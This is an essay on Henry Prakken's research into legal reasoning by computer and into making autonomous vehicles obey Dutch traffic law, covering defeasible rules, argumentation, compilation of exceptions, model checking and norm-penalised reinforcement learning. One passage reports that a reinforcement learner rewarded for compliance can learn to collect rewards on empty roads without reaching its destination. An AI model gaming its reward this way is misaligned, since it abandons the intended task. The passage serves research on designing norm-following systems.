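# Henry Prakken on normative reasoning and law-abiding autonomous systems

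## Computers that apply the law and machines that must obey it

Henry Prakken is professor of artificial intelligence and law at Utrecht University. His field, AI and law, models legal reasoning by computer and builds tools for legal tasks. He is known there for logics of legal argument, formal systems in which a program builds reasons for and against a legal claim and works out which of them hold up. In a 2016 position paper, *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law*, and again in 2017, he turned to the related problem of how to design machines that obey the law, as more and more of them act without a person deciding each step. His main case is the self-driving car under Dutch traffic law.

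He came to this from law and philosophy. The *Curriculum Vitae of Henry Prakken* lists degrees in both subjects from Groningen (1985 and 1988) and a doctorate from the law faculty of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in 1993. His thesis became a book, *Logical Tools for Modelling Legal Argument* (1997), about how lawyers reason when rules have exceptions and legal sources contradict each other. From 2004 to 2023 he held a chair in the Groningen law faculty alongside a post in Utrecht's computing department, and then became full professor in Utrecht. His two inaugural addresses, in 2005 and 2024, describe the same simple model of legal reasoning and reject it for much the same reasons. His work on autonomous machines was something of a side interest, since the papers of 2025 and 2026 that Utrecht University lists under his name are mostly about precedent and argument.

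### Law as a set of axioms

The simple model represents legal rules as if-then statements in a logical language and the facts of the case in the same language. Whatever follows from the two together is the legal answer. In *Law and Logic*, Prakken and Sartor (2015) formalise this with a set L of norms (rules that oblige, forbid or permit behaviour, plus the definitions that go with them) and a set F of facts. A legal conclusion φ holds in the case if F ∪ L logically entails φ. Their example is a logic program that Marek Sergot and colleagues wrote in the 1980s for the British Nationality Act. One of its rules makes a person a British citizen if they were born in the UK, on or after the day the Act took effect, to a parent who met a further condition on the date of birth. Other rules define that condition, and the conditions in those rules are defined in the same way.

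In the 1970s and 1980s, law looked like an easy field for AI. Medical programs such as MYCIN, which diagnosed infections, needed knowledge that doctors often could not put into words, whereas legal knowledge seemed to be already written down in statutes. Rule-based systems did work well where there were many cases to process. In *Can Computers Argue Like a Lawyer?*, Prakken (2024) reports that Dutch research from the 1980s and 1990s found legal defects in more than half of the decisions on social assistance. Civil servants were struggling with too many regulations, cross-references and calculations, which computers handle well. Prakken credits rule-based systems with improving that work.

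He objects to the model as an account of what lawyers do. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so they write in general terms ("duty of care") and add general exceptions ("unreasonable"). Someone has to decide what those words cover in each case, and the parties have every reason to disagree. The law also has social purposes, and courts occasionally refuse to apply a rule that plainly fits the facts, because the outcome would be unjust. Even establishing the facts can require a lot of everyday knowledge about the world. In a benefits office, a human official handles all this by describing the applicant's situation in legal terms before the program starts, and can depart from its advice afterwards.

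### Exceptions, conflicts and words of uncertain reach

Better logic removes some of these difficulties and leaves others untouched, so it pays to keep them apart.

A defeasible rule is a rule whose conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. The example that Prakken, in *Logical Models of Legal Argumentation* (2021), uses comes from contract law. An offer and an acceptance create a binding contract, except where the person accepting was insane at the time. As long as nobody produces evidence of insanity, one may conclude that there is a contract. Once the evidence comes in, that conclusion has to go. Standard deductive logic has no room for this, because there a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Logics that do allow it go by the name of nonmonotonic logics. One way of writing the contract rule in such a logic is:

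r1: Offer & Acceptance & ~Exception(r1) ⇒ BindingContract

r2: Insane ⇒ Exception(r1)

The sign ~ means "it is not provable that". If the only facts are an offer and an acceptance, the program cannot prove an exception, so r1 implies that there is a contract. If we add the fact Insane, r2 implies an exception, which blocks r1.

A rule conflict arises when two rules apply to the same case and give incompatible results. For example, general contract law and the law on labour contracts may conflict over an agreement, and a statute may provide that the labour rules take precedence. If there is no such provision, lawyers follow general principles and prefer the more specific rule, the more recent one, or the one from the higher source (a constitution over a statute). Nonmonotonic logics can also handle rule conflicts by ranking the rules.

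A vague term has no sharp boundary. Under Dutch unemployment law, for example, someone who turned down "suitable employment" could lose part of their benefit. A job twenty minutes from home is near enough to be suitable and a job four hours away is not, but no exact travel time separates the two.

A term has open texture if its meaning does not settle in advance whether it covers unforeseen cases. Measuring the facts more precisely does not solve this problem. Prakken (2005), in *Argumentatiemanagement voor Juristen* ("Argumentation Management for Lawyers", the Groningen address), gives the example of "waste", a term that determined whether someone needed a permit under Dutch environmental law. The Supreme Court took waste to be whatever people ordinarily call waste, while the Crown, then an appeal authority in such matters, took it to be whatever is no longer in use. They disagreed about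 whether rubble is waste when someone tips it into a ditch to fill it. A program can show its user both readings, but only if a person has entered both beforehand.

Prakken considers exceptions and conflicts the smaller problem. Legislation usually ranks its own rules well enough to give one clear outcome. Lawyers disagree more often about what the words of a single rule mean for the case in front of them.

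### The murderous heir and the seven-day excuse

*Riggs v. Palmer* is an American inheritance case that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made famous. A grandson killed his grandfather and then claimed his share of the estate. Inheritance law as written entitled him to it, but the court denied his claim on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing.

A rule-based system with a rule that heirs receive their share will award the grandson his, even though he killed his grandfather. Adding the obvious exception, "unless the heir would profit from his own wrongdoing by inheriting", does not change the result. The facts on file are that he is an heir and that he killed the deceased, and nothing in the system connects those facts with profiting from wrongdoing. Prakken points out that the only solution is to represent explicitly that inheriting from a grandfather one has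 killed amounts to profiting from one's wrongdoing. But whoever writes that rule has already solved the case. Somebody would also have to anticipate every other kind of case, such as an heir who forged the will, withheld a medicine, or killed in self-defence.

In 2005 Prakken had used the same case to make a different criticism. A purely deductive system needs a consistent set of rules, so the exception for murder has to be added to the main rule as an extra condition. The program must then check whether each heir murdered the deceased. Lawyers do not treat exceptions that way. Nonmonotonic logic solves this problem by letting a program assume that there is no exception until evidence of one turns up. It can represent an exception once a human being has recognised it, but it does not help with recognising it. This is why Prakken can cite *Riggs* in one place as a case for nonmonotonic logic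 and in another as a case against relying on it.

(All this concerns programs that reason from rules people have written out. A large language model can produce arguments about a murderous heir without any such rule. Prakken acknowledged in 2024 that these models can argue like a lawyer; his complaint at that time was that they were unreliable and that nobody could trace how they reached an answer.)

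The second case comes from a working system. Prakken takes it from Van Eck's 2018 doctoral thesis on automated government decisions in the Netherlands. By law, a late application for benefits was inadmissible unless the applicant had a reasonable excuse for the delay. The designers had to encode "reasonable excuse" in the system, so they wrote a rule that applicants no more than 7 days late have one and anyone later does not.

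A computer can apply that rule without error, but it is no longer a rule about excuses. Someone who forgot for three days is excused, while someone who spent nine days in hospital is not. Prakken's own objection is that the designers fixed the meaning of "reasonable excuse" for everyone beforehand, when it is ultimately a matter for the judge, who will often look at the circumstances. He grants in a footnote that the trouble such systems have with unusual cases seems to follow from a deliberate political choice to put standardisation and legal certainty above justice in the individual case. A legislature can reasonably make that choice, but it is harder to defend when a software team makes it while filling in a knowledge base.

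Prakken would like a better system to generate and compare arguments about whether two cases are alike. Suppose a judge has ruled that an applicant who was ill had a reasonable excuse for being late, and the next applicant is late because her child was ill. One side can argue that family life deserves the same protection as health, and the other that the agency has an interest in processing applications efficiently. The technique for this is formal argumentation, which draws conclusions by building arguments for and against a claim and computing which survive attack. His Utrecht colleagues have built a modest version for the Dutch police, for people who think a web shop has cheated them. Non-delivery is an argument for fraud, and a well-known quality mark on the shop is an argument against it. The program computes which argument prevails and advises the citizen whether a complaint makes sense.

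### When nobody is there to take the advice

All of these programs advise a person, but the position paper is about machines that act without a person to advise. Prakken calls a system autonomous if its programmer has not fully specified its behaviour. Such systems can do things that the law regulates when humans do them. Self-driving cars have to obey traffic law. A care robot may spill coffee over an iPad or fail to give a patient medication on time. A fridge that orders food when supplies run out has to respect contract law. The law of war requires autonomous weapons to distinguish combatants from civilians, not to attack where the expected civilian harm is out of proportion to the expected military benefit, and to use force only where it is necessary to defeat the adversary.

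Prakken argues that settling who is liable leaves the design problem unchanged. Even if the law holds the owner responsible for everything the car does, the owner needs a car whose behaviour keeps the owner within the law, and somebody still has to work out how to build one.

Part of the problem is familiar. A computer is again applying norms to facts, so rule conflicts, open texture and unforeseen exceptions all come along. But Prakken also sees a good many differences from the older work of supporting lawyers and officials:

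- The machine has to determine the legal status of its own acts. In many cases no human will be able to check or override the result.
- It deals with future acts, where legal tools mostly deal with past ones. It therefore has no evidential problem in the lawyer's sense, that is, no disputed past event to prove.
- It has to decide at run time, about one particular action in the immediate future. People who draft contracts or plan their taxes also look ahead, but they have time, and they usually think about whole classes of actions.
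- Most of its cases are mundane. A self-driving car has to get from A to B within the traffic rules, and it never has to rule on who was responsible for a collision.
- It has no adversary. Prakken added this point in 2017: no opposing party contests the machine's reading of the law as it acts, so he expects less need for argumentation than in a courtroom.
- It has less need to explain itself, because the primary task is to produce lawful behaviour. If something goes wrong and ends up in court, a log file of the system's internal actions may be enough.
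- It has aims besides obeying the law. People build cars for transport, and the car has to balance legal considerations against others, which is why Prakken calls its behaviour rule-guided.

The benefits systems succeeded because an official put the facts into legal terms for them and could overrule them. A machine that acts alone has no such official, which is the most immediate obstacle to reusing the technique, and Prakken thinks it unlikely that the technique will carry over. But the cases are mundane, and if the questions of classification and interpretation on an ordinary drive are simple enough, the machine might be able to take over the official's role completely. Prakken left that open in 2016, and the answer depends heavily on which body of law the machine has to obey and how precise that law's rules are.

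## Rule conflicts, exceptions and vague terms in traffic law

Few bodies of law would be easier for an autonomous vehicle to follow than traffic law. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), Prakken goes through the Dutch rules and finds them fairly precise. One reason is that the road is simpler and more predictable than most of what the law regulates. Another is that drivers have to coordinate within seconds, so two drivers at a junction cannot reason from first principles about who should go first. There is also little traffic legislation, and it does not change often. The rules rarely depend on what a driver was thinking. The one article that refers to fault mainly allows heavier penalties after a serious accident, so a car can ignore it when deciding how to drive.

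Most of the concrete rules are in the Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations 1990 (RVV). The Road Traffic Act 1994 (WVW), a statute that outranks the RVV, has only a few rules on how to drive. Both the preprint and the published version of the article label some RVV rules "WVW". The official text, Staatsblad's *Reglement verkeersregels en verkeerstekens 1990* (1990), shows that the duty to keep right (Article 3) and the ban on using the hard shoulder (Article 43(3)) are in the RVV. The error matters a little, because a program that assigned the keep-right rule to the WVW would rank it too high.

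The claim about stability is reasonably accurate. The regulations in Staatsblad (1966) already ranked officials' instructions above signs, and signs above the general rules, as the law still does. But individual rules change. Article 15 makes drivers give way to traffic from the right, and in 1990 it had three exceptions, one of which made cyclists give way to motor vehicles. The version Prakken quoted in 2017 has only the other two. A car still programmed with the 1990 text would fail to give way to cyclists from the right, who now have priority.

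### Article 5 and the other open terms

Article 5 WVW is much less precise than the specific traffic rules. It forbids any behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede other traffic. Prakken treats it both as a fallback prohibition for dangerous or obstructive behaviour that no specific rule covers and as a general exception to the specific rules. If doing what the RVV requires or permits would endanger someone, Article 5 takes precedence. For example, a driver who could only keep right by running over a fallen cyclist has to move left.

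The RVV also contains vague terms. Drivers may sound the horn only to avert a threat of danger, may use the hard shoulder only in an emergency, and may not make unnecessary noise. They must keep right "as much as possible", which Prakken takes to mean as far as is reasonable in the traffic at the time. Other conditions are easy for people to judge but hard to detect with sensors, such as whether a pedestrian "moves with difficulty" or whether a yellow light is too close for the driver to reasonably stop.

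In the short conference version, *On Making Autonomous Vehicles Respect Traffic Law*, Prakken (2017) refers to "a considerable number" of vague and open-textured terms. In the longer article he counts only three genuinely open norms, all in the WVW, and considers vagueness a smaller problem than in other areas of law. The two statements are compatible, since the specific rules of the RVV spell out much of what counts as danger. But Article 5 applies whenever a car is driven, so the low count is only mildly reassuring.

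### How the law ranks its own rules

Rule conflicts are common in Dutch traffic law, and the law resolves most of them itself. Sometimes it states a priority outright:

- Traffic signs go before traffic rules (Article 63 RVV), and temporary signs before permanent ones (63a).
- If several speed limits apply, the lowest one counts (63b).
- Traffic lights go before signs on who gives way (64).
- Instructions from authorised officials go before signs and rules (84). A driver may not block a junction, but has to stop on one if a police officer says so.

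When no article states which rule takes priority, the usual principles for ranking rules are mostly enough. Preferring the more specific rule works well here because the drafters of the RVV deliberately separated general rules from exceptions. Article 5 of the WVW overrides the RVV because the WVW ranks higher.

Occasionally neither method works. Article 54 requires drivers who change lanes, reverse or turn around to give way to all other traffic, which can conflict with the ordinary priority rules. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court established that Article 54 overrides those rules. Any formal version of the law written before that decision would have lacked the ranking needed to resolve the conflict.

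### Keeping right, with priorities

Prakken considers the representation of conflicting rules and their priorities a problem that AI and law has essentially solved. His example uses three rules, which look like this in a slightly shortened notation:

r3: OnPublicRoad ⇒ Must(KeepRight)

r13: InTrafficJam ⇒ not Must(KeepRight)

r82: OfficialOrders(x) ⇒ Must(x)

The numbers are those of the RVV articles. r13 outranks r3 because it is more specific, and r82 outranks both because Article 84 says so. (Prakken's paraphrase limits Article 13 to motorways. The text in Staatsblad covers traffic jams on any carriageway with several lanes in the same direction, so the exception also helps a car stuck on a wide city street.)

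One system that can reason with these rules is ASPIC+, a framework for formal argumentation that Prakken developed with Sanjay Modgil. A program that uses it first builds every argument that the facts and rules allow, then looks for attacks between them. Two arguments with contradictory conclusions attack each other, and an attack of this kind succeeds unless the attacker is the weaker of the two. In this example each argument uses a single rule, so the weaker argument is the one with the lower-ranking rule. An argument can also attack the use of a rule by showing that an exception applies, and that kind of attack succeeds whatever the ranking. Finally, the program works out which arguments survive. An argument is *in* if everything that successfully attacks it is out, and *out* if something that successfully attacks it is in.

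When a car is in a traffic jam and no official is in sight, r3 supports argument A, that the car must keep right, and r13 supports argument B, that it need not. The two arguments attack each other, but only B's attack succeeds, because r3 ranks lower than r13. Nothing else attacks B, so B is in, A is out, and the car may choose another lane.

Now a police officer waves traffic into the right-hand lane. This gives a third argument, C, from r82 to the conclusion that the car must keep right. C and B contradict each other, and r82 ranks higher, so C is in, B is out, and the car must keep right. Argument A also comes back in, because only B had defeated it.

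If the officer instead waves traffic *out of* the right-hand lane, there is an argument D that the car must not keep right. D conflicts with A, but the program needs a further rule to detect this. Neither "must keep right" nor "must not keep right" is the direct negation of the other, so someone has to specify that a car cannot have both obligations. D does not conflict with B, because B only removes the duty to keep right, which is compatible with an order to leave the lane.

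If neither rule had taken priority over the other, as with Article 54 before 2002, both attacks would have succeeded, and neither argument would have been accepted on a cautious evaluation. A legal adviser can report that the law is unsettled, but a car at a junction still has to act, presumably by giving way.

### Keeping right, with the exceptions written out

A program can work with the rules in this form, but engineers would have difficulty showing that a design is lawful. For example, if they want the car to take the fastest-moving lane in a traffic jam, they cannot rely on Article 13 alone, because a higher-ranking rule may override it and Article 13 does not list such rules. They would have to check the whole rule set for every design decision.

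So Prakken suggests doing the work in two stages. People first write a version that follows the structure of the legislation, priorities included. A program then compiles it into a version in which each rule carries its own exceptions, and the engineers link their design to that second version. As evidence that this is feasible he cites Delgrande and Schaub, who in 2000 systematically translated a logic with priorities into one without. He recommends compilation at least for cars that do not themselves reason about the law. His compiled version comes to this, with ~ again meaning "it is not provable that":

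r3: OnPublicRoad & ~Exception(r3) ⇒ Must(KeepRight)

E1: InTrafficJam ⇒ Exception(r3)

E2: OfficialOrders(not KeepRight) ⇒ Exception(r3)

r13: InTrafficJam & ~Exception(r13) ⇒ not Must(KeepRight)

E3: OfficialOrders(not KeepRight) ⇒ Exception(r13)

The last step, predicate completion, turns the "if" of the exception rules into "if and only if". There is then an exception to r3 if and only if the car is in a traffic jam, an official orders it not to keep right, or one of the other listed conditions holds. The engineers can link the fastest-lane policy to r13 and the complete list of its exceptions, and they know exactly what the car has to check.

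E3 appears to be wrong, however, because it does not cover an order to *keep* right. Such an order conflicts with Article 13, whereas an order to leave the right-hand lane does not. When an officer waves a traffic jam into the right-hand lane, E1 blocks r3, but nothing triggers E3. Rule r13 therefore implies that the car need not keep right, while r82 implies that it must. The compiled rules no longer include the priorities that would have resolved this contradiction. Worse, a fastest-lane policy linked to r13 would look lawful while the car was disobeying the police.

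Deleting "not" from E3 fixes the error, which also appears in the completed list of exceptions to Article 13 and in the published version. It is probably a copying mistake from E2, and it doesn't affect the argument for compilation. But since an expert can make a mistake when compiling three rules by hand, it does suggest that having a program do the compiling is a good idea.

### Twenty-four miles per hour

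The examples so far described the facts in the legal terms the rules use, such as a traffic jam or an official's order. With Article 5, the facts do not come in those terms, as a similar case from California illustrates. For safety reasons, Google had capped its self-driving cars at 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit, and police stopped one that was doing 24 mph with a long queue behind it. California law forbids holding up the normal flow of traffic by driving too slowly, unless safety, a slope or the law requires the lower speed. Prakken thinks the same behaviour would violate Article 5 in the Netherlands.

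When a car drives at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with eleven cars behind it, no two rules conflict, so priorities between rules are not needed. The speed limit forbids driving faster than 35 mph but does not permit every lower speed, and Article 5 therefore acts as the fallback prohibition. A program can easily contain the rule "if the car impedes traffic, its behaviour is unlawful", but it lacks a way to determine from these facts whether the car impedes traffic, or whether the low speed was necessary for safety.

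As in the case of the murderous heir, nonmonotonic logic does not supply that step. The same gap occurs in ordinary rules. Where a service road runs to the right of the main carriageway, the duty to keep right as much as possible would, taken literally, send all through traffic onto the service road. Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the main Dutch roads, addresses whether signs are needed to prevent this in its *Vraagbaak RVV 1990 en BABW*, a collection of questions and answers. It answers that many exceptions to the basic rule are conceivable, and that those in the official explanatory notes really just specify what "as much as possible" means. So an exception to a rule can be the same thing as an interpretation of a vague term in it, and logic can process either only after a person has seen the problem.

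### Why past cases are little help

Lawyers interpret open terms with the help of earlier decisions, and researchers in AI and law have written programs that imitate this. The best known is Kevin Ashley's HYPO, from around 1990, which uses precedents to generate arguments for both sides from the facts of a new case. For a car, the obvious precedents would be the decisions on Article 185 WVW, which makes the owner of a motor vehicle liable for injury to pedestrians and cyclists except in cases of force majeure.

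Dutch courts almost never accept force majeure as a defence. A technical defect does not qualify, and unusual weather generally does not either. Drivers must expect people to cross the road suddenly or cycle without lights, which one court remarked is not unusual in a city like Amsterdam. If the victim is under fourteen, the defence requires recklessness bordering on intent on the child's part. Prakken concludes that drivers should generally do everything reasonable to avoid collisions and expect others to make mistakes. Beyond that, the decisions vary, depend on the details of each case, and yield few rules.

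Prakken doubts that HYPO-style reasoning would help a car. The programs are designed for adversarial settings, and a car has no adversary. A car also needs reliable conclusions about how to drive, which this body of cases cannot support. The first reason seems weaker, because a program can weigh arguments for and against "this speed is careful enough" without an opponent, as the Dutch police program for web-shop fraud weighs the arguments about a complaint.

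The second reason is harder to get around, and it also applies to statistical approaches. According to Prakken, a statistical model of case law requires a known and stable set of relevant factors, many decided cases, and little noise or inconsistency among them. The Dutch cases meet none of these requirements. One could add that nearly all of them begin with a collision, whereas an autonomous car mostly has to handle ordinary situations, such as choosing a speed when passing a bus stop. Prakken does see a use for the cases in design, as a source of test situations.

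### Agreed standards, and who may set them

Prakken proposes that a car needs only "a policy for compliance which operationalises the concept", such as a constraint on its behaviour or a test it has to pass, rather than the full meaning of "danger" or "as much as possible". Government and industry could agree on such standards, and insurers' internal guidelines for settling liability among themselves might help. Prakken takes both ideas from a 2016 RAND report on the United States. He expects the method to work for the vague terms in the RVV but to be harder to apply to Article 5 and the liability rules. The standards would still need an explicit link to the legislation.

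A driving standard looks a lot like the seven-day rule for a "reasonable excuse", but that rule decided who lost their benefits. A driving standard can be stricter than the law, in which case nobody loses any rights if the line is in a slightly odd place. But being strict is not always safe. Google's 25 mph cap was this kind of policy, and it kept cars well clear of causing "danger" but made them "impede" traffic. Article 5 forbids both, so setting a speed that avoids both requires a judgement about what the law means.

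An agreement between carmakers and insurers does not bind a court. Insurers' guidelines address who pays after an accident, not what a driver should have done. An answer from Rijkswaterstaat is useful guidance but is not binding. The government could put a standard into the RVV, but Article 5 would still override it under the same ranking that made the formalisation work. A judge could then find that a car had endangered someone even though it fully met the standard. Only the legislature could rule this out, by changing the statute. Without such a change, a standard is a well-informed prediction of what courts will accept. That may be good enough for most driving, and it is better than each manufacturer guessing on its own.

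### Later attempts to formalise vague rules

Lukas Westhofen and colleagues worked with a carmaker and a law firm to formalise 111 German rules for motorway driving. Their report appears in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022). They gave many of the vague terms both a narrow and a wide definition. For example, German drivers must "generally" leave enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front. Vehicles in a convoy and cars pulling away after waiting in traffic are exceptions, but nobody can list all the exceptions. The program reports a violation only when the gap is too small and the situation is certainly an ordinary one (no convoy, and a speed above 10 metres per second). It reports compliance only if the gap is large enough in every situation that might be ordinary. It therefore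 reports neither violation nor compliance when a car pulls away close behind another at 5 metres per second.

This approach avoids false precision, since the program leaves unclear cases unresolved. It also gives a rough idea of how much of the law is hard to formalise. The team could formalise 62% of the 111 rules completely. The other rules depended on terms that the team could define only partly or not at all. There were fewer than 60 of these, out of more than 600 terms, and about half were vague legal concepts. This fits Prakken's view that traffic law is mostly precise, though a few vague terms evidently affect many rules.

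Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues (2022) formalise Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic, a nonmonotonic logic with operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. They represent Rule 140 as a general prohibition on overtaking and a permission that overrides it if the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can safely overtake. The structure is the same as in the keep-right example. They point out that a car can hardly follow phrases such as "clear view" and "safely overtake" without further interpretation. In the logic, "can safely overtake" is a single unanalysed condition, and another part of the system uses a calculated threshold to determine whether it holds.

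In a paper in Borges and colleagues' volume, the Queensland team describe a test with 40 overtaking manoeuvres in eight traffic scenarios. In each scenario, one manoeuvre was clearly legal, one was clearly illegal and three were borderline. Ordinary drivers and experts then judged the same manoeuvres. In the clear cases, their judgements matched the program's 84% of the time on legality and 86% on the reason. In the borderline cases, both figures were 59%.

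The team take the 59% as a sign that the borderline cases really were borderline. They may be right, but a misplaced threshold could produce the same figure, and the experiment doesn't rule that out. It also measures only opinions. The team acknowledge that under Australia's constitution only the courts can interpret the rules authoritatively, so, as with Prakken's standards, there is no official answer to compare the program with.

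A more recent project leaves the vague terms aside for now. In *Mind the Gaps*, Galileo Sartor (not Prakken's co-author Giovanni Sartor), Wyner and Contissa (2025) encoded rules on junctions from the UK Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into the logic programming language Prolog. This was meant to let people and cars work from the same text. They simulated cars, ambulances and pedestrians moving around three roads with two junctions, with the vehicles querying the rules before entering a junction. The simulation assumed that the vehicles' sensor readings were correct.

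Software "monitors" detected possible violations, such as a vehicle not stopping at a red light, and a "validator" then checked whether the rules permitted the act. A car that ran the light had committed a punishable violation, but an ambulance was excused. The demonstration works, but the rules already included the exception for ambulances. One of the encoded rules requires drivers at a stop sign to wait for a "safe gap" in the traffic, and much of the Code uses phrases such as "take extra care" or "look around". Sartor and colleagues note that people know how to deal with such phrases, but that machines cannot be assumed to. They leave this vagueness, known as open texture, to future work, along with a fuller treatment of rule priorities.

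## Three ways to make a machine comply: guarantees, reasoning and training

Engineers can use formal traffic rules in three ways to make a car comply. They can check the car's design against the rules before it drives, build the rules into the car, or let the car learn from examples and use the rules to test it. Prakken discussed these options in 2017 as regimentation, reasoning and training, respectively.

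Regimentation means designing a system so that it cannot show unwanted behaviour. Engineers have always treated ordinary machines this way. A lawnmower that stops when the user lets go of the handle does not need to know the safety rules, because its designers knew them. Engineers check compliance before the machine goes into use, ideally by proof. Prakken worries that the more autonomous a system is, and the more complex its surroundings, the less anyone can predict its inputs and behaviour. A guarantee in advance then becomes impossible or loses much of its value.

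In the reasoning approach, the car contains an explicit representation of the law and uses it to infer what it may do while driving. This approach is limited because the car must put the facts into legal terms itself, a task officials performed for older legal programs.

In the training approach, the car learns lawful behaviour from many examples through machine learning. It contains no explicit legal rules, and developers test whether it complies but get no guarantee that it will. Prakken thought training might be realistic for fairly modest systems, but that for a robot in daily life it might amount to giving a computer common sense. He also thought carmakers already relied on it heavily. As evidence, he quoted a March 2016 Google report that described giving the car basic abilities to detect road users and unfamiliar objects, and then lots of practice.

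### Does a trained car need a formal specification?

Prakken argues that all three approaches need the law in a form that a computer can process, although this is obvious only for the reasoning approach. His argument starts from good practice in AI and law, where developers link each part of a design to the law behind it so that they can check the design and update it when the law changes. Carmakers instead tested cars with "play books" of situations that a car had to handle, according to a 2014 article by Ronald Leenes and Federica Lucivero. A play book may leave out or oversimplify rules, and this is hard to notice when nobody has written down the law it is based on.

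Prakken argues that designers need a formal version of the relevant articles. The rules can override one another, so designers have to reason with them as a set, and they can't do that reliably from a version in ordinary language alone. Lawmakers could also use the formal version to check whether the regulations resolve all their own conflicts.

The weakest step is from reasoning reliably to reasoning formally. Lawyers work with ranked rules all the time without formalising them. Dutch traffic law is also short, stable and mostly precise by Prakken's account, so a few traffic lawyers could probably give sound verdicts on several hundred test situations. In his 2016 position paper, Prakken asked only for "at least some form of semi-formal representation". The mistake in his hand-compiled exception to Article 13 shows how easily an expert can slip when working through priorities without a program,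 but it was a mistake in a formalisation.

The number of tests is a stronger argument. Developers may run a trained car through millions of simulated situations, and do it again after each round of training. Lawyers cannot check by hand whether the car broke the law in every run, but a program can if it has rules it can process. This practical argument covers only the precise rules. For "danger" in Article 5, developers still need human judges or an agreed standard.

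### What a proof can cover

Model checking is the most developed technique for giving guarantees in advance. Engineers describe a system as a set of states with possible steps between them, and write a property in a formal language, for example that the car never enters a junction on a red light. A program then searches the reachable states for one that violates the property. If there is none, the property holds for the model. Jan Broersen proposed in 2014 to verify autonomous systems this way. As Prakken describes the proposal, the checker compares the system's behaviour with an external model of correct behaviour, and the system itself does not reason with that model.

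Prakken objects that nobody can model everything that might happen on a road, but engineers do not have to verify the whole car at once. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) cite his article in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* and keep the traffic rules in a separate program, RoTRA, which advises the driving system. The car sends RoTRA a context (ordinary driving or an emergency), its beliefs about the situation and its intentions. RoTRA returns a list of actions, with "must" for legal duties and "should" for recommendations. For example, if a car has left a foggy area with its fog lights on, the list says that it must turn them off. The list also includes the general duties to drive with care, to show consideration for others and not to drive dangerously.

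The driving system still makes the decision, so it is useful to prove that it never ignores a "must". The checker only needs to cover the combinations of beliefs and advice that the decision-making part could receive. These come from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody has to foresee what happens on the road. Prakken's doubt then applies mainly to the beliefs, because a car that mistakes a red light for a shop sign could satisfy the property and still run the light.

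Collenette and colleagues suggested such a proof but did not carry one out. They went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand, left out those that make no sense for a self-driving car (one warns drivers against tinted glasses in poor visibility), and wrote 313 rules in Prolog. A query took about a thousandth of a second, fast enough for a car to repeat it constantly while driving.

They then simulated cars on a simple grid in three situations: a traffic light, a slow vehicle to overtake, and a right turn across oncoming traffic. One car followed all the advice and drove well. Another, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "musts". It obeyed the traffic lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing the slow vehicle and made its right turn in front of oncoming traffic.

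Collenette and colleagues write that this second car was, strictly speaking, driving legally, but also that it violated the duties of care and consideration, which RoTRA labels "must". It is hard to see how both can be true. The simulated car probably had no way of turning "consideration" into a manoeuvre, so the instruction had no effect. Similarly, a proof that a car never ignores a "must" would guarantee nothing wherever the "must" is vague.

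RoTRA also lacks the ranking of rules that Prakken's argument depends on. A rule applies if the car's beliefs and intentions include everything the rule mentions and the context matches. Within one context, extra beliefs can therefore add advice but never withdraw it. If a police officer waves a car through a red light, the program will return both a duty to stop and a duty to go, unless the red-light rule includes the condition that no officer is present. Collenette and colleagues recognise that the Highway Code implicitly ranks people directing traffic above signs and signs above ordinary rules, but they did not model this ranking and leave the car to resolve conflicts.

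### Training with penalties

More recent work brings formal norms into the training itself. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which behaviour earns the most over time. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an account by two of the researchers, explains why simply adding a reward for compliance can fail to teach the program a norm. The rule that a car must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing also holds, logically, when there are no pedestrians. A car rewarded whenever the rule holds may therefore learn to collect rewards on empty roads instead of reaching its destination.

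Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, penalise violations instead. (A restraining bolt is the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.) For each norm, the engineers write a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually" and "until", for the condition under which the program breaks the norm. In the example, the condition is that at some point there are pedestrians at the crossing and the car does not stop. The reward for taking action a in state s becomes:

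R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − r1·V1(s, a) − … − rN·VN(s, a)

R is the ordinary reward for the task. Each V is 1 if the step breaks the norm in question and 0 otherwise, and each r is the penalty for that norm.

In an earlier version, the researchers had to find the penalties by trial and error. The 2025 method starts from a ranking of the norms and calculates the smallest penalties that enforce it. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the best behaviour under these penalties breaks the highest-ranked norm as little as possible, then the next one as little as that allows, and so on down the ranking. Violations in the distant future count for less. The program pursues its task as well as these priorities allow. The proof covers only optimal behaviour, so a program that has not finished learning may do worse.

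They tested the method on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore on a small map and sells them at a market. In one test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and avoid dangerous areas, but the only route led through one. When the program had only the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With the deadline ranked above the ban, it crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid but stayed out of a second, even though the route through it offered more resources.

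Another test involved a contrary-to-duty norm, which applies once someone has broken another norm. The merchant had to give up its goods if bandits attacked it in a dangerous area, and it did so when the simulation forced it through one. A third test banned cutting wood, with an exception that took effect after 15 steps and only for a merchant who had no wood. Cutting wood carried a penalty of 88.1 points, and the exception restored exactly that amount. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut the second once the exception applied, and then obeyed the ban again.

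A trained program can thus learn to respect priorities and exceptions like those in the keep-right example, at least on a small map. It doesn't reason about the norms, but the researchers had to write every norm formally, which fits Prakken's view of what training needs. They also gave the program the facts in the right terms, since the simulation labels each dangerous area as dangerous. The method also requires a lot of computation. Calculating the penalties for the two norms in the market test took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

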